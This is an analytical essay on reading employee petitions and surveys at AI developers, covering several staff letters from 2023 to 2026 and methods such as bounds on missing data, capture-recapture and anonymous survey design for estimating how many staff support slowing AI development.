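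Granovetter's basic model also assumes that everyone can see how many people have joined. Employees are more likely to know what their own team is doing, at least before a letter is public. *Pacing the Frontier* was published with 1,134 names, so anyone who had been waiting for a thousand others to sign could then have joined. By 2 August the total had risen 17% to 1,324, according to Willison. There was therefore no large wave of signatures after publication, but any cascade may have happened earlier, while the letter was circulating privately.

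### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, most of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The letter is a well-documented example of near-unanimity at an AI developer, but it is not evidence about any safety position.

The journalist Kara Swisher reported early on Monday that 505 of 700 employees had signed, a figure repeated in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the count at 738 out of about 770 by 5:10 pm Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member whom many blamed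 for Altman's removal, also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted what he had done.

OpenAI employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The investors had not yet transferred the money, and the sale was in danger if Altman did not return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. One employee later conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

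Some staff also felt social pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, and Aschenbrenner described similar pressure. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* suggested that signing had become "just what an OpenAI employee does". By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, so each of them was conspicuous. Thezvi said that a large proportion of the non-signers had left within six months and found this suspicious. Retaliation would explain it, but people who were unhappy about Altman's return also had their own reasons to leave.

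The 97% figure is more misleading for some of the letter's positions than for others. Employees who wanted Altman back to avoid losing a fortune still wanted him back, so actual support for his return may have been almost as high as the count. The letter also accused the board of incompetence, and some may have signed for the money without believing that. The threat to join Microsoft was probably the least sincere part. A former employee told reporters it was "sort of a bluff", and a current one said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. These accounts come from a handful of people, so we can't infer from them how many of the 747 signed against their own judgement.

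### The "right to warn" letter of June 2024

The 13 people who signed the June 2024 letter faced pressure not to sign. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them openly, and published the letter less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up exit terms that restricted criticism by former staff. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

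Signing *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence (2024)* was risky because the signers accused their employers of silencing people, not because they believed AI was dangerous. The letter supports its warnings about AI with official statements, including a declaration in which representatives of 29 countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

Each signature is good evidence that the signer was sincere, since a person who did not care had nothing to gain by signing. The total of 13 is close to useless for estimating how many colleagues agreed, because it could have come from a workforce where 5% agreed or one where 60% did. Fear probably reduced the number of signatures, but the organisers may also have approached only a small circle, and nothing suggests that they ran a mass petition across the companies.

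### A letter to show where colleagues stood

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow military uses of their models that Anthropic had refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse as well. The letter was partly a message to colleagues. Its stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026), which the employees who wrote it thought would stop the government from playing the companies off against one another.

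The organisers checked that signers worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous in public. This was sensible because an anonymous signature still adds to the total seen by colleagues who won't sign until enough others have. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the first Thursday evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported a total of more than 450, about half of them anonymous, and TechRadar later reported almost a thousand.

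That growth fits Granovetter's model, but circumstances were also changing. On the Friday, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, which made it safer for them to sign. News coverage was bringing the letter to more people. Even so, when Engadget counted, almost 400 Google employees had signed, about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The letter may have encouraged people who already wanted to speak, but a Google employee could not tell from it whether most of her colleagues agreed with her.

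### A petition with the employers' blessing

*Pacing the Frontier* contained a request to the government but none to employers, unlike the "right to warn" letter and "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic announced its support on the day of publication. OpenAI also endorsed it, stating that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording, so it is unsurprising that the text contains little an OpenAI manager would object to. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his public comment with the company's policy and then wrote that he strongly agreed.

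The other two large employers were less welcoming. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of publication that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Signing may therefore have pleased managers at Anthropic but annoyed some at Meta.

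Both Anthropic and OpenAI approved of the letter, yet the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic. One possible reason is that Amodei signed and Altman does not appear on the first-day list, which would mean that the gap in signing exaggerates the gap in opinion. Another possible reason is that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, attracts people who are already worried about AI. In that case, much of the gap in signing would reflect a real difference in opinion.

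| Letter | Signers | Main pressures on the count | Likely error if read as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | 747 of 770 | Share sale, conspicuous non-signers | Too high, especially for the threat to leave |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 | Fear of the employer, probably low reach | Too low, by an unknown amount |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Almost 1,000 | Challenge to the employers, eased by anonymity | Probably too low |
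| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | Endorsement at two companies, limited reach | Probably too low overall, though some signers may have followed their leaders |

### What anonymous signatures reveal

The first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* gives the employer of each anonymous signer, so it is possible to compare companies.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
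|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Without the anonymous option, the total would have been between 867 and 1,134, depending on how many anonymous signers would have used their names instead. Google's count could have fallen by more than a third. So a petition that requires names will look less popular than an equally popular one that doesn't.

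For at least some signers, then, using their own name had a drawback even when the request was mild and two employers approved. The overall share of unnamed signers is about half of that in February, when staff were challenging their companies' leaders. In an even more direct challenge, more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive about the company's use of AI, and all of them were unnamed (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). People seem to hide their names more when they are criticising their employer, although organisers' rules also affect the numbers.

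The differences between companies in July fit this explanation only partly. Google, which did not endorse the letter, has the highest share of anonymous signers. Its staff may well remember that it fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel. But Meta, whose chief executive was openly dismissive, has a low share, although that figure depends on just 11 people. Anthropic, the most supportive employer, has a higher share than OpenAI. Its anonymous signers presumably had other worries, such as online abuse, future employers or the US government, which had recently forced the company to suspend two of its models for several weeks, as Nolan reported. Some may value their privacy. At any of these companies, the staff most afraid of being identified may not have signed at all.

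We can't estimate how many supporters stayed silent from the share of signatures that are anonymous, because some supporters may be too frightened to sign even anonymously. Suppose 100 people at one company agree with a letter, and 80 sign by name and 20 anonymously. At another company 1,000 people agree and the same numbers sign, but the other 900 are too frightened to sign at all. The anonymous share is 20% at both companies, although the first has no silent supporters and the second has 900.

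Google's 35% could mean that fear was common there and that many more supporters never signed, or that the anonymous option worked well and brought in most of the people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Which explanation is right depends partly on whether employees trusted the organisers to keep their names secret. The organisers had to check where signers worked, so an employee who did not trust them had no safe way to sign.

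## Turning a signature count into a range of support

By the evening of 28 July 2026, 350 people at OpenAI had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and about 10,100 had not, according to the tally that thezvi reprinted. If all 350 meant what they signed, at least 3.3% of the staff agreed with the letter. From the signatures alone, the share could be as high as 100%, because all of the other 10,100 may have agreed without signing.

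### Adding assumptions one at a time

Any narrower range depends on assumptions about the people who did not sign. The economist Charles Manski, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), starts from the point that no conclusion can be drawn from data without assumptions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He therefore recommends first working out what the data show under assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, then adding stronger ones to see how much each narrows the range. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide range.

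For missing data, Manski splits the population into the people whose answers are known and the people whose answers are not. Applied to a petition, this gives

support = (share who signed × agreement among signers) + (share who did not sign × agreement among non-signers).

The range for OpenAI is so wide because 96.7% of its staff did not sign, and anywhere from none to all of them could agree.

Researchers often handle missing data by assuming that it is "missing at random", meaning that the people who did not answer have the same views, on average, as those who did. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It makes no sense for a petition, because every signer agrees, so the assumption would put support at 100% at every company with at least one signer.

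The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954 but later decided that the errors it gave were too large to be useful. Manski's answer is that if the defensible range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. Cochran's objection is reasonable, since a legislator can do very little with "3.3% to 100%", but a single figure would hide the assumptions behind it. It is better to state those assumptions so that others can dispute them.

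### A model of signing

To sign a petition, an employee has to come across it and then decide to add her name. Let *n* be the number of signers and *N* the size of the workforce. Let *r* be reach, *p* latent support, *s* the signing rate of reached people who agree, and *f* the signing rate of reached people who don't. Then

*n*/*N* = *r*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Inside the brackets, *ps* is the share of reached staff who agree and sign, and (1 − *p*)*f* is the share who don't agree but sign anyway. Multiplying by *r* accounts for the staff who never had the chance. Solving for support gives

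*p* = (*n*/(*Nr*) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The term *n*/(*Nr*) is the share of reached staff who signed. If nobody agreed with the letter, that share would be *f*, and if everyone agreed, it would be *s*. The formula calculates how far the actual share is from *f*, as a fraction of the distance from *f* to *s*.

For OpenAI, *n* is 350 and *N* is 10,473. The other values in this example are invented. Suppose the letter reached half of the staff, and 20% of the supporters it reached signed, along with 1% of the non-supporters. Then 350 of about 5,237 reached employees signed, or 6.7%. The rate would be 1% if nobody agreed with the letter and 20% if everybody did. The actual rate is 5.7 points into that 19-point range, so support is about 30%. As a check, 30% of the reached staff is about 1,570 supporters, who would add about 313 signatures, and the other 3,670 or so employees would add about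 37.

Other assumptions give very different answers from the same 350 signatures.

| Reach (assumed) | Signing rate of supporters (assumed) | Signing rate of non-supporters (assumed) | Share of reached staff who signed | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 1% | 11.1% | 53% |
| 80% | 40% | 1% | 4.2% | 8% |

The signature count rules out some combinations of reach and signing rates. If the letter had reached only 10% of OpenAI's staff and 20% of the supporters it reached had signed, it would have had about 210 sincere signers even if everyone there agreed. It received more than that, so the formula gives support above 100%, which means at least one of those values is wrong. A negative result is also a sign of a wrong value. If the letter had reached 50% of staff and 7% of the non-supporters it reached had signed, it would have received about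 367 signatures even if nobody agreed, more than it actually received.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that supporters and non-supporters were equally likely to see the letter. This is doubtful for a petition that employees passed to one another, since people who worry about AI probably know others who do. If the letter reached 80% of supporters but only 40% of everyone else, and the signing rates were still 20% and 1%, the estimate would fall from 30% to 19%, even though overall reach would still be close to half.

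### What each assumption buys

Few people could defend exact values for reach or the signing rates, but many would accept limits on them. The limits in the last three rows below are invented, and each row keeps the assumptions above it unless noted.

| Assumption | Range of support at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Everyone who signed agrees | 3.3% to 100% |
| The letter reached at most 80% of staff, and at most 40% of reached supporters signed | 10% to 100% |
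| It reached at least 30% of staff, and at least 20% of reached supporters signed | 10% to 56% |
| Up to 1% of reached non-supporters may have signed too, so not all signers agree | 8% to 56% |

Raising the floor requires assuming that the petition missed some supporters, which hardly anyone would dispute. Lowering the ceiling is harder to justify because it requires assuming a minimum signing rate among supporters, and that rate could be close to zero at a company where people were afraid. Someone who rejects the 20% minimum must return to a ceiling of 100%. Economists use the same technique on surveys. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a study of poverty in Australia, shows how to obtain bounds by assuming limits on how likely people with a given outcome are to drop out of the survey.

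### Which unknown matters most

We can find out by starting from the first set of assumptions for OpenAI, which gave 30%, and changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Values tried | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| Signing rate of supporters | 10% to 40% | 63% to 15% |
| Reach | 30% to 80% | 53% to 17% |
| Headcount | 20% lower to 20% higher | 39% to 24% |
| Signing rate of non-supporters | 0% to 2% | 33% to 26% |
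| Signatures | 330 or 350 | 28% or 30% |

The signing rate of supporters affects the estimate most, followed by reach. If all signers are supporters, only the product of the two matters, so halving either one doubles the estimate. Disagreements about the count, such as between the 330 OpenAI signers in the copy akrolsmir posted and Trask's 350, have little effect by comparison.

The signing rate of non-supporters is unimportant here only because the letter got a fair number of signatures. At a hypothetical company where 2% of the staff signed and reach was 80%, support would be 12.5% if no non-supporters signed and less than 3% if 2% of them did. With so few signatures, a handful of people who signed to please a colleague could account for most of the total.

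Signing rates vary too much to borrow one from an earlier petition. When about 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the November 2023 letter about Altman's dismissal, a forum commenter, in *Just to clarify*, counted the signers among one research paper's authors and found that only five of the nine who still worked at the company had signed. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the example suggests that signing rates can differ between teams even when almost the whole company signs.

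Another way to get a plausible signing rate is to find a petition on a question that people have also voted on. In 2019, a petition on the UK Parliament's website asked the government to cancel Brexit. It collected about 6.1 million signatures, more than any earlier petition on the site. About 16.1 million people had voted to remain in the European Union in the 2016 referendum. That is 38 signatures for every 100 Remain votes, although some Remain voters had accepted the result and some signers had been too young to vote. If OpenAI supporters had signed at the same overall rate, support there would be about 9%. But almost everyone in Britain had heard of Brexit, and no one had to sign in front of an employer. Since 38% is probably close to the highest rate a petition can reach, 9% is better read as a low estimate than as a typical one.

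### How an organiser could measure the unknowns

Organisers can measure reach if they plan for it before a petition starts. If they send each employee a personal link, the delivery log shows how many links arrived and how many people opened them. If the petition spreads from colleague to colleague, they can count the visitors who confirm a work email address, which gives a minimum for reach. They should keep only the totals, because a list of everyone who opened the petition and didn't sign would be dangerous if a manager got it, and would make people afraid to open the petition.

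A log can't show how many of the people who read the letter agreed with it. To estimate that, the organisers need to ask a random sample of non-signers. In an invented example, they contact 200 non-signers at OpenAI, all of them answer, and 60 agree with the letter. Support is then the 3.3% who signed plus 30% of the remaining 96.7%, or about 32%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This estimate needs no assumptions about signing, and the signatures contribute only 3 of the 32 points.

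The same sample can also be used to estimate the signing rate among supporters who saw the letter. Suppose that 100 of the 200 had seen it and 30 of those agreed with it. Scaling up to all non-signers gives about 1,520 employees who saw the letter and agreed with it but did not sign. Adding the 350 signers gives about 1,870 supporters who saw the letter, of whom 19% signed. The organisers of a later petition at the same company would have at least one measured value to start from.

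Asking people why they did not sign can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does something similar with missing HIV results in Malawi. Some people's results were missing for reasons unrelated to whether they had the virus. Treating those people separately narrows the bounds on how common the virus was, and the more of them there are, the narrower the bounds become. An employee who missed the letter because she was on holiday is like one of those people. If half of OpenAI's staff missed it for reasons unrelated to their views, the lowest possible level of support rises from 3.3% to 6.7%. The highest stays at 100%, because everyone who saw the letter and declined to sign may still have agreed with it.

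Some of the 200 would not reply, and they might differ from those who did, so the organisers should record how many reminders each person needed. If 40% of the people who answer at once agree with the letter but only 25% of those who answer after a reminder do (again invented numbers), the people who never answer may well agree even less often. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses such records to correct estimates of voter turnout, which are biased because people who are interested in politics are more likely both to vote and to answer election surveys. Its method also assumes, roughly, that whether someone voted affects their willingness to respond in the same way at the first attempt and the second.

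### Does 4% mean little support?

Staff who didn't sign may still support the petition, so the 4% who signed at the three companies could reflect different levels of support. The table shows what would have to be true at each level for 4% to sign, leaving aside insincere signatures and the problem with Google's headcount.

| If support were | Share of all supporters who must have signed |
|---|---|
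| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 5% |

If support was only 10%, more than four in ten supporters must have signed by the first evening. That is a higher rate than the Brexit petition reached after months of national argument. For example, the letter would have had to reach 80% of the staff, and just over half of the supporters who saw it would have had to sign. That is possible for a mild request that two of the employers endorsed, but it would be a high rate for a letter that had until then circulated privately. The 4% figure does not show that support is low, and very low support is one of the less likely explanations for it.

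### Does the count prove wide support?

Many people who welcomed the letter concluded instead that support was broad. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Metz and Ghaffary reported that Anthropic wrote of "broad agreement across the field".

People at nearly a dozen firms signed the list. Fortune (2026) was right to find this breadth striking in an industry with so much commercial pressure. But the number of firms represented doesn't measure the share of people who agree inside each one. A dozen companies could each have a convinced minority of 10%, and the list would still contain names from all of them.

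The signature count is compatible with majority support but doesn't prove it. If half of the staff agreed, about one supporter in 12 would have signed, which seems quite realistic. With the limits used above for OpenAI, support could be anywhere from 8% to 56%, so a majority is possible there, but only near the top of the range.

Thezvi makes a more careful argument: the letter got more support than he had expected, so it should change people's minds about how much support there is. A surprisingly high count is evidence of higher support, but also of wider reach and a higher signing rate. Suppose an observer expected 175 signatures at OpenAI and saw 350. Support may be twice what he thought, the organisers may have reached twice as many people, or the company's approval may have made supporters twice as willing to sign. The observer should raise his estimate of all three somewhat, so his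 estimate of support will rise but by much less than double.

### Why a ranking by signatures may not be a ranking by support

The shares who signed (9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google) probably can't be used to rank how worried the three workforces are. That ranking would be justified if supporters at each company were about equally likely to see the letter and sign it, but the figures make this hard to believe. The assumptions that gave 30% support at OpenAI (reach of 50%, and signing rates of 20% for supporters and 1% for others) would put support at Anthropic at 98%. The assumptions that gave 53% for OpenAI make Anthropic's result impossible, because only 6% of its staff would have signed even if all of them agreed with the letter.

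Supporters at Anthropic were therefore probably more likely to see and sign the letter, which the chief executive had signed himself. A large enough difference could reverse the ranking. For example, if the letter reached 90% of Anthropic's staff, and half of the supporters who saw it signed along with 1% of the others, support there would be 20%. That is below the 30% estimated for OpenAI, even though the share of staff who signed was almost three times as high at Anthropic.

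Leaving aside insincere signatures, Anthropic has less support than OpenAI only if its supporters were more than 2.9 times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. That is a big difference, so the ranking of these two is probably right, even if the gap in support is much smaller than the signatures suggest. The gap between OpenAI and Google is smaller and Google's denominator is unreliable, so their order is almost no evidence of which has more support.

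### What the growth of the count shows

The number of signatures kept rising after publication, but more and more slowly.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | The Next Web |
| 29 July | 1,224 | thezvi |
| 30 July | 1,273 | Le360 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison |

The letter gained 90 names in the first day after publication, 49 in the next and about 17 a day after that. The new signers probably already agreed with the letter and had only just heard about it, since many employees are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in those five days. The growth therefore mostly shows how many people the letter was reaching.

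Anyone who updates the count therefore has to update reach as well. If OpenAI's total had also risen by 17%, to about 409 (an invented figure), using 409 with the old reach of 50% would raise the estimate from 30% to 36%. That increase would be wrong if the extra signatures came from extra reach, because support would not have changed.

The slowdown may also help to estimate reach at the start. After 28 July the letter was in the news around the world, and most staff at these companies must have heard of it within days. If everyone had heard of it by 2 August, and those who heard later were as willing to sign as those who heard on the first day, then first-day reach was 1,134 signatures divided by 1,324, or 86%. With that reach and the same signing rates as before, support at OpenAI would be only about 15%.

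The weak point is the assumption that people who hear about the letter late are as willing to sign as those who hear early. Someone who reads about it in the news may be less likely to sign than someone whose colleague sends it and asks them to. Latecomers may also think that one more name makes no difference after a thousand others, or not realise that the list is still open. If they were much less willing to sign, the count would level off even though the letter had reached only a small part of the staff. An observer who knew how many new visitors the signing page got each day could tell whether this had happened. New visitors would keep coming without signing if latecomers were less willing, but would fall off along with signatures if the letter had run out of people to reach.

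### Estimating the pool of signers from two letters

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If they mark 100 fish, later catch 80 and find marks on 20 of these, then a quarter of the pond's fish seem to have marks, and the pond holds about 400. This method, called capture-recapture, can be applied to two petitions at the same company. If *n*₁ people signed the first, *n*₂ signed the second and *m* signed both, then

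pool of potential signers = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

As an invented example, suppose that 200 employees sign one safety letter, 150 sign another and 60 sign both. The formula gives a pool of 500 potential signers. The two lists together contain 290 different people, which leaves an estimated 210 who might have signed but didn't sign either letter.

The pool leaves out part of latent support, because employees who agree but would never sign anything have no chance of appearing on either list. At a company where many supporters are afraid to sign, the pool could be a small part of those who agree.

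Even as an estimate of potential signers, the result is too low when the same people tend to sign every letter. Suppose the true pool is 1,000 people, made up of 100 activists who each have an 80% chance of signing any given letter and 900 others who each have a 10% chance. Each letter would get about 170 signatures, 80 from activists and 90 from the rest. About 73 people would sign both, 64 of them activists. The formula then gives a pool of about 396, less than half the real one, because the large overlap among activists makes it look as though most potential signers have already signed.

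Other problems push the estimate up by reducing the overlap between the lists. *Pacing the Frontier* and the February letter about military uses of AI are the obvious pair to compare, but they take different positions, so some people would sign only one of them, whatever the size of the pool. Staff who left or joined between February and July could not sign both.

Anonymous signatures cause a more serious error, because an observer can't match them between letters. About three-quarters of the July signers gave a name, compared with about half of the February signers at one count. If people chose anonymity independently each time, only about 38% of those who signed both letters would be identifiable on both lists. Using this reduced overlap with the full totals would make the estimated pool about 2.6 times too large. Using only named signers for both totals and the overlap would avoid that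 error, but people who hide their name once are likely to do so again, which would tend to make the estimate too low.

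## Surveying staff and judging existing surveys

Unlike a petition, a survey records people who disagree as well as those who agree, and each "no" lowers the maximum level of support consistent with the data. But nobody appears to have published a large survey of staff at the main AI developers on whether development should slow down. Existing surveys cover small groups or AI researchers in general, and knowing how to run a good survey helps in judging their value.

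### Deciding whom to invite

Survey organisers first need a list of everyone in the workforce. A company can take one from its payroll, but outsiders have to build theirs from LinkedIn, published papers and personal contacts. A list built only from papers leaves out recruiters, sales staff and engineers who never publish, and nobody can correct for this later because those people had no chance to answer.

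Once the organisers have a list of employees, they can invite everyone or draw a random sample. At a large company the sample is often better, because they can spend more effort on each person. Suppose they invite all 5,000 employees and 10% answer, or pick 500 at random and persuade 70% to answer (invented numbers). The first survey gets 500 answers and the second only 350, but the views of 90% of the people invited to the first remain unknown, compared with 30% for the second.

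An open link that employees forward to one another is the worst way to distribute a survey. It spreads among friends, as a petition does, and the organisers can't calculate a response rate without a list of who received it.

The subject of the invitation also affects who answers. AI Impacts presented its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to published researchers as a survey about progress, not danger, so people who feared AI had no special reason to take part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a version of one of the same questions. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The wording and answer format differed slightly and more than two years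 had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who attends such an event.

Some people routinely ignore survey invitations. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she hadn't responded to AI Impacts' survey because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

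### Proving employment without giving a name

Organisers have to check that each answer comes from an employee and that nobody answers twice. Sending a personal link to each work email address lets them do both, but it also lets them match every answer to a name.

Two organisations can avoid this by dividing the work. The first checks that an employee controls a work email address and lets her draw a random code. It records that she has drawn a code, but not which one. The second collects the answers and accepts each code only once, without learning who holds it. Employees should wait a few days before using their codes so that the two organisations can't match people to answers by comparing times.

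A cryptographic method called a blind signature gives stronger protection. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The employee writes down a code and seals it in the envelope. The first organisation then stamps the outside, and the carbon paper copies the stamp onto the paper inside. The employee now has a stamped code that the organisation has never seen.

Neither method hides the invitation from an employer who can read work email. Organisers can reduce this risk by sending everyone on the list the same message and asking people to answer on their own devices. Some employees still won't trust the promise of anonymity, so organisers can also use question formats that hide each person's true answer even from the organisers themselves.

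### Wording the question

A survey question should match the position being measured as closely as possible. Someone estimating support for *Pacing the Frontier* could take the request that Metz and Ghaffary quote and ask whether the US government should support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The answers should range from strong support to strong opposition, with a "don't know" option. Each stronger position needs its own question.

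Small changes in what a question asks can produce very different headlines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A journalist could use the survey to show either that experts are worried or that a large minority think the worry is excessive.

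AI Impacts found an even larger effect when it asked about the same future in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

Organisers can test for such effects by splitting the sample randomly in half and giving each half a different wording. For instance, one half could rate the statement that the government should support pacing tools, and the other half the statement that it should not. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and comparing the two halves shows how much this affects the results.

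They should also decide in advance how to count "don't know" answers. Suppose they invite all 600 employees of two small developers, 240 answer, and 150 of these agree with the position (invented numbers, used again below). Support is then 62.5% of respondents. If 40 of the other 90 chose "don't know", leaving them out would raise the figure to 75%. Those 40 people belong in the denominator because they are part of the workforce.

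### Reminding people

The first organisation knows who has drawn a code, so it can remind everyone else without knowing what anyone answered. It can also change the codes' first letter after each reminder. The analysts can then compare late answers with early ones, as long as each batch is large enough to hide individuals.

A single question that takes ten seconds to answer is worth sending to people who have not responded after two or three reminders. Some employees who would never complete a long survey may answer it, and their views help show what the silent staff think. Sending more than two or three reminders may annoy people or make them suspect that someone is watching whether they take part.

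### Weighting the answers

Some groups of staff are more likely to answer than others, and weighting corrects for this by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Each answer gets a weight equal to the number of staff in the group divided by the number in that group who answered. The table shows this calculation for the 600 employees of the two invented companies, A and B.

| Group | Staff | Answers | Agree | Weight of each answer |
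|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, technical, senior | 40 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| A, technical, junior | 160 | 100 | 70 | 1.6 |
| A, other jobs, senior | 20 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| A, other jobs, junior | 80 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| B, technical, senior | 40 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| B, technical, junior | 120 | 60 | 33 | 2 |
| B, other jobs, senior | 20 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B, other jobs, junior | 120 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 600 | 240 | 150 | |

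Junior technical staff at A make up 27% of the workforce but 42% of respondents, and they agree more often than most. Multiplying the number who agree in each row by that row's weight and adding the results gives 352 of the 600 employees, or 58.7%. Weighting therefore lowers the estimate by about 4 points.

Weighting works only if the people who didn't answer resemble those in the same group who did. Among junior technical staff at A, 70 of the 100 who answered agree, so weighting assumes that 70% of the 60 who didn't answer also agree. But if worried staff were more likely to answer, fewer of those 60 agree, and we can't tell this from the table. Suppose that in every row the staff who didn't answer agree 20 percentage points less often than those who did. True support would then be about 47%, but the weighted estimate would still be 58.7%.

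Weighting also requires reliable staff numbers for each group, which outsiders rarely have. Some groups are so small that one person's answer counts heavily. A common remedy is to adjust the weights until the weighted sample matches the totals for company, job type and seniority separately, rather than for every combination of the three.

### Hiding small groups

The table above is suitable for the analysts but not for publication, because it could reveal how individuals answered. Only five senior staff in other jobs at B answered, and two agreed. A manager who knows three of the five well could probably guess how the other two answered. Organisers therefore set a minimum, such as ten answers per group, and leave out or merge any group below it.

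Leaving out one row isn't enough if readers can work it out from the others. If the organisers published the results for all 25 people in other jobs at A and for the 20 junior ones, anyone could subtract to get the five senior people's answers. The organisers would have to hide a second figure too, or publish only the combined one. Unanimous results can reveal people's answers even in a large group. If all 30 respondents from a team say they distrust their managers, anyone known to have responded has lost their anonymity.

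Written comments need the same care, since a remark about an unreleased model may identify its author better than a job title would.

### What the missing answers could change

In the invented survey, 40% of the staff answered and 62.5% of those agreed. As with a petition, support in the whole workforce is

(0.40 × 62.5%) + (0.60 × agreement among those who didn't answer).

Staff who answered and agreed make up 25% of all staff. Support therefore has a floor of 25%, if none of the silent staff agree, and a ceiling of 85%, if all of them do. The ceiling is below 100% because 90 people answered without agreeing. Without further assumptions, the gap between floor and ceiling always equals the share who didn't answer, here 60 points. Weighting the answers changes neither the floor nor the ceiling, because it adds no information about the silent staff.

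If the organisers can defend the claim that between 30% and 62.5% of the silent staff agree, the range for all staff narrows to between 43% and 62.5%. The 62.5% limit for silent staff assumes that they are no more supportive than those who answered, which is plausible if a safety group ran the survey and worried staff were keener to reply. That assumption would be wrong at a company where supporters were more afraid to answer than opponents. The 30% limit might come from the people who replied only to the last reminder, if 30% of them agreed.

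The organisers could say that most staff agree only if support among the silent staff were at least 42%, and the assumed range allows it to be lower. A headline of "62.5% of staff" would hide this problem. If the 600 had been a random sample from a larger workforce, sampling error would also widen the range by about 3 points at each end.

### The published surveys

Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) covered people who worked on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI. Conjecture, a company founded to work on AI safety, surveyed its own staff in 2023. AI Impacts and Field surveyed researchers regardless of employer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews did the same in October 2026.

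| Survey | Invited | Answered | A main result | Does it cover developers' staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | About 117 | 44 (38%) | Median 20% chance of losing much of the future's value through too little safety research | Partly |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | Its staff | 23 (rate unpublished) | Median 70% chance of extinction from AI getting out of control | One small company |
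| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 18,459 authors | 2,778 (15%) | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar | Only as part of a wider group |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 experts | 111 (10%) | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Only as part of a wider group |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Unreported | 103 | Nearly 40% want advanced AI development to slow down | Only as part of a wider group |

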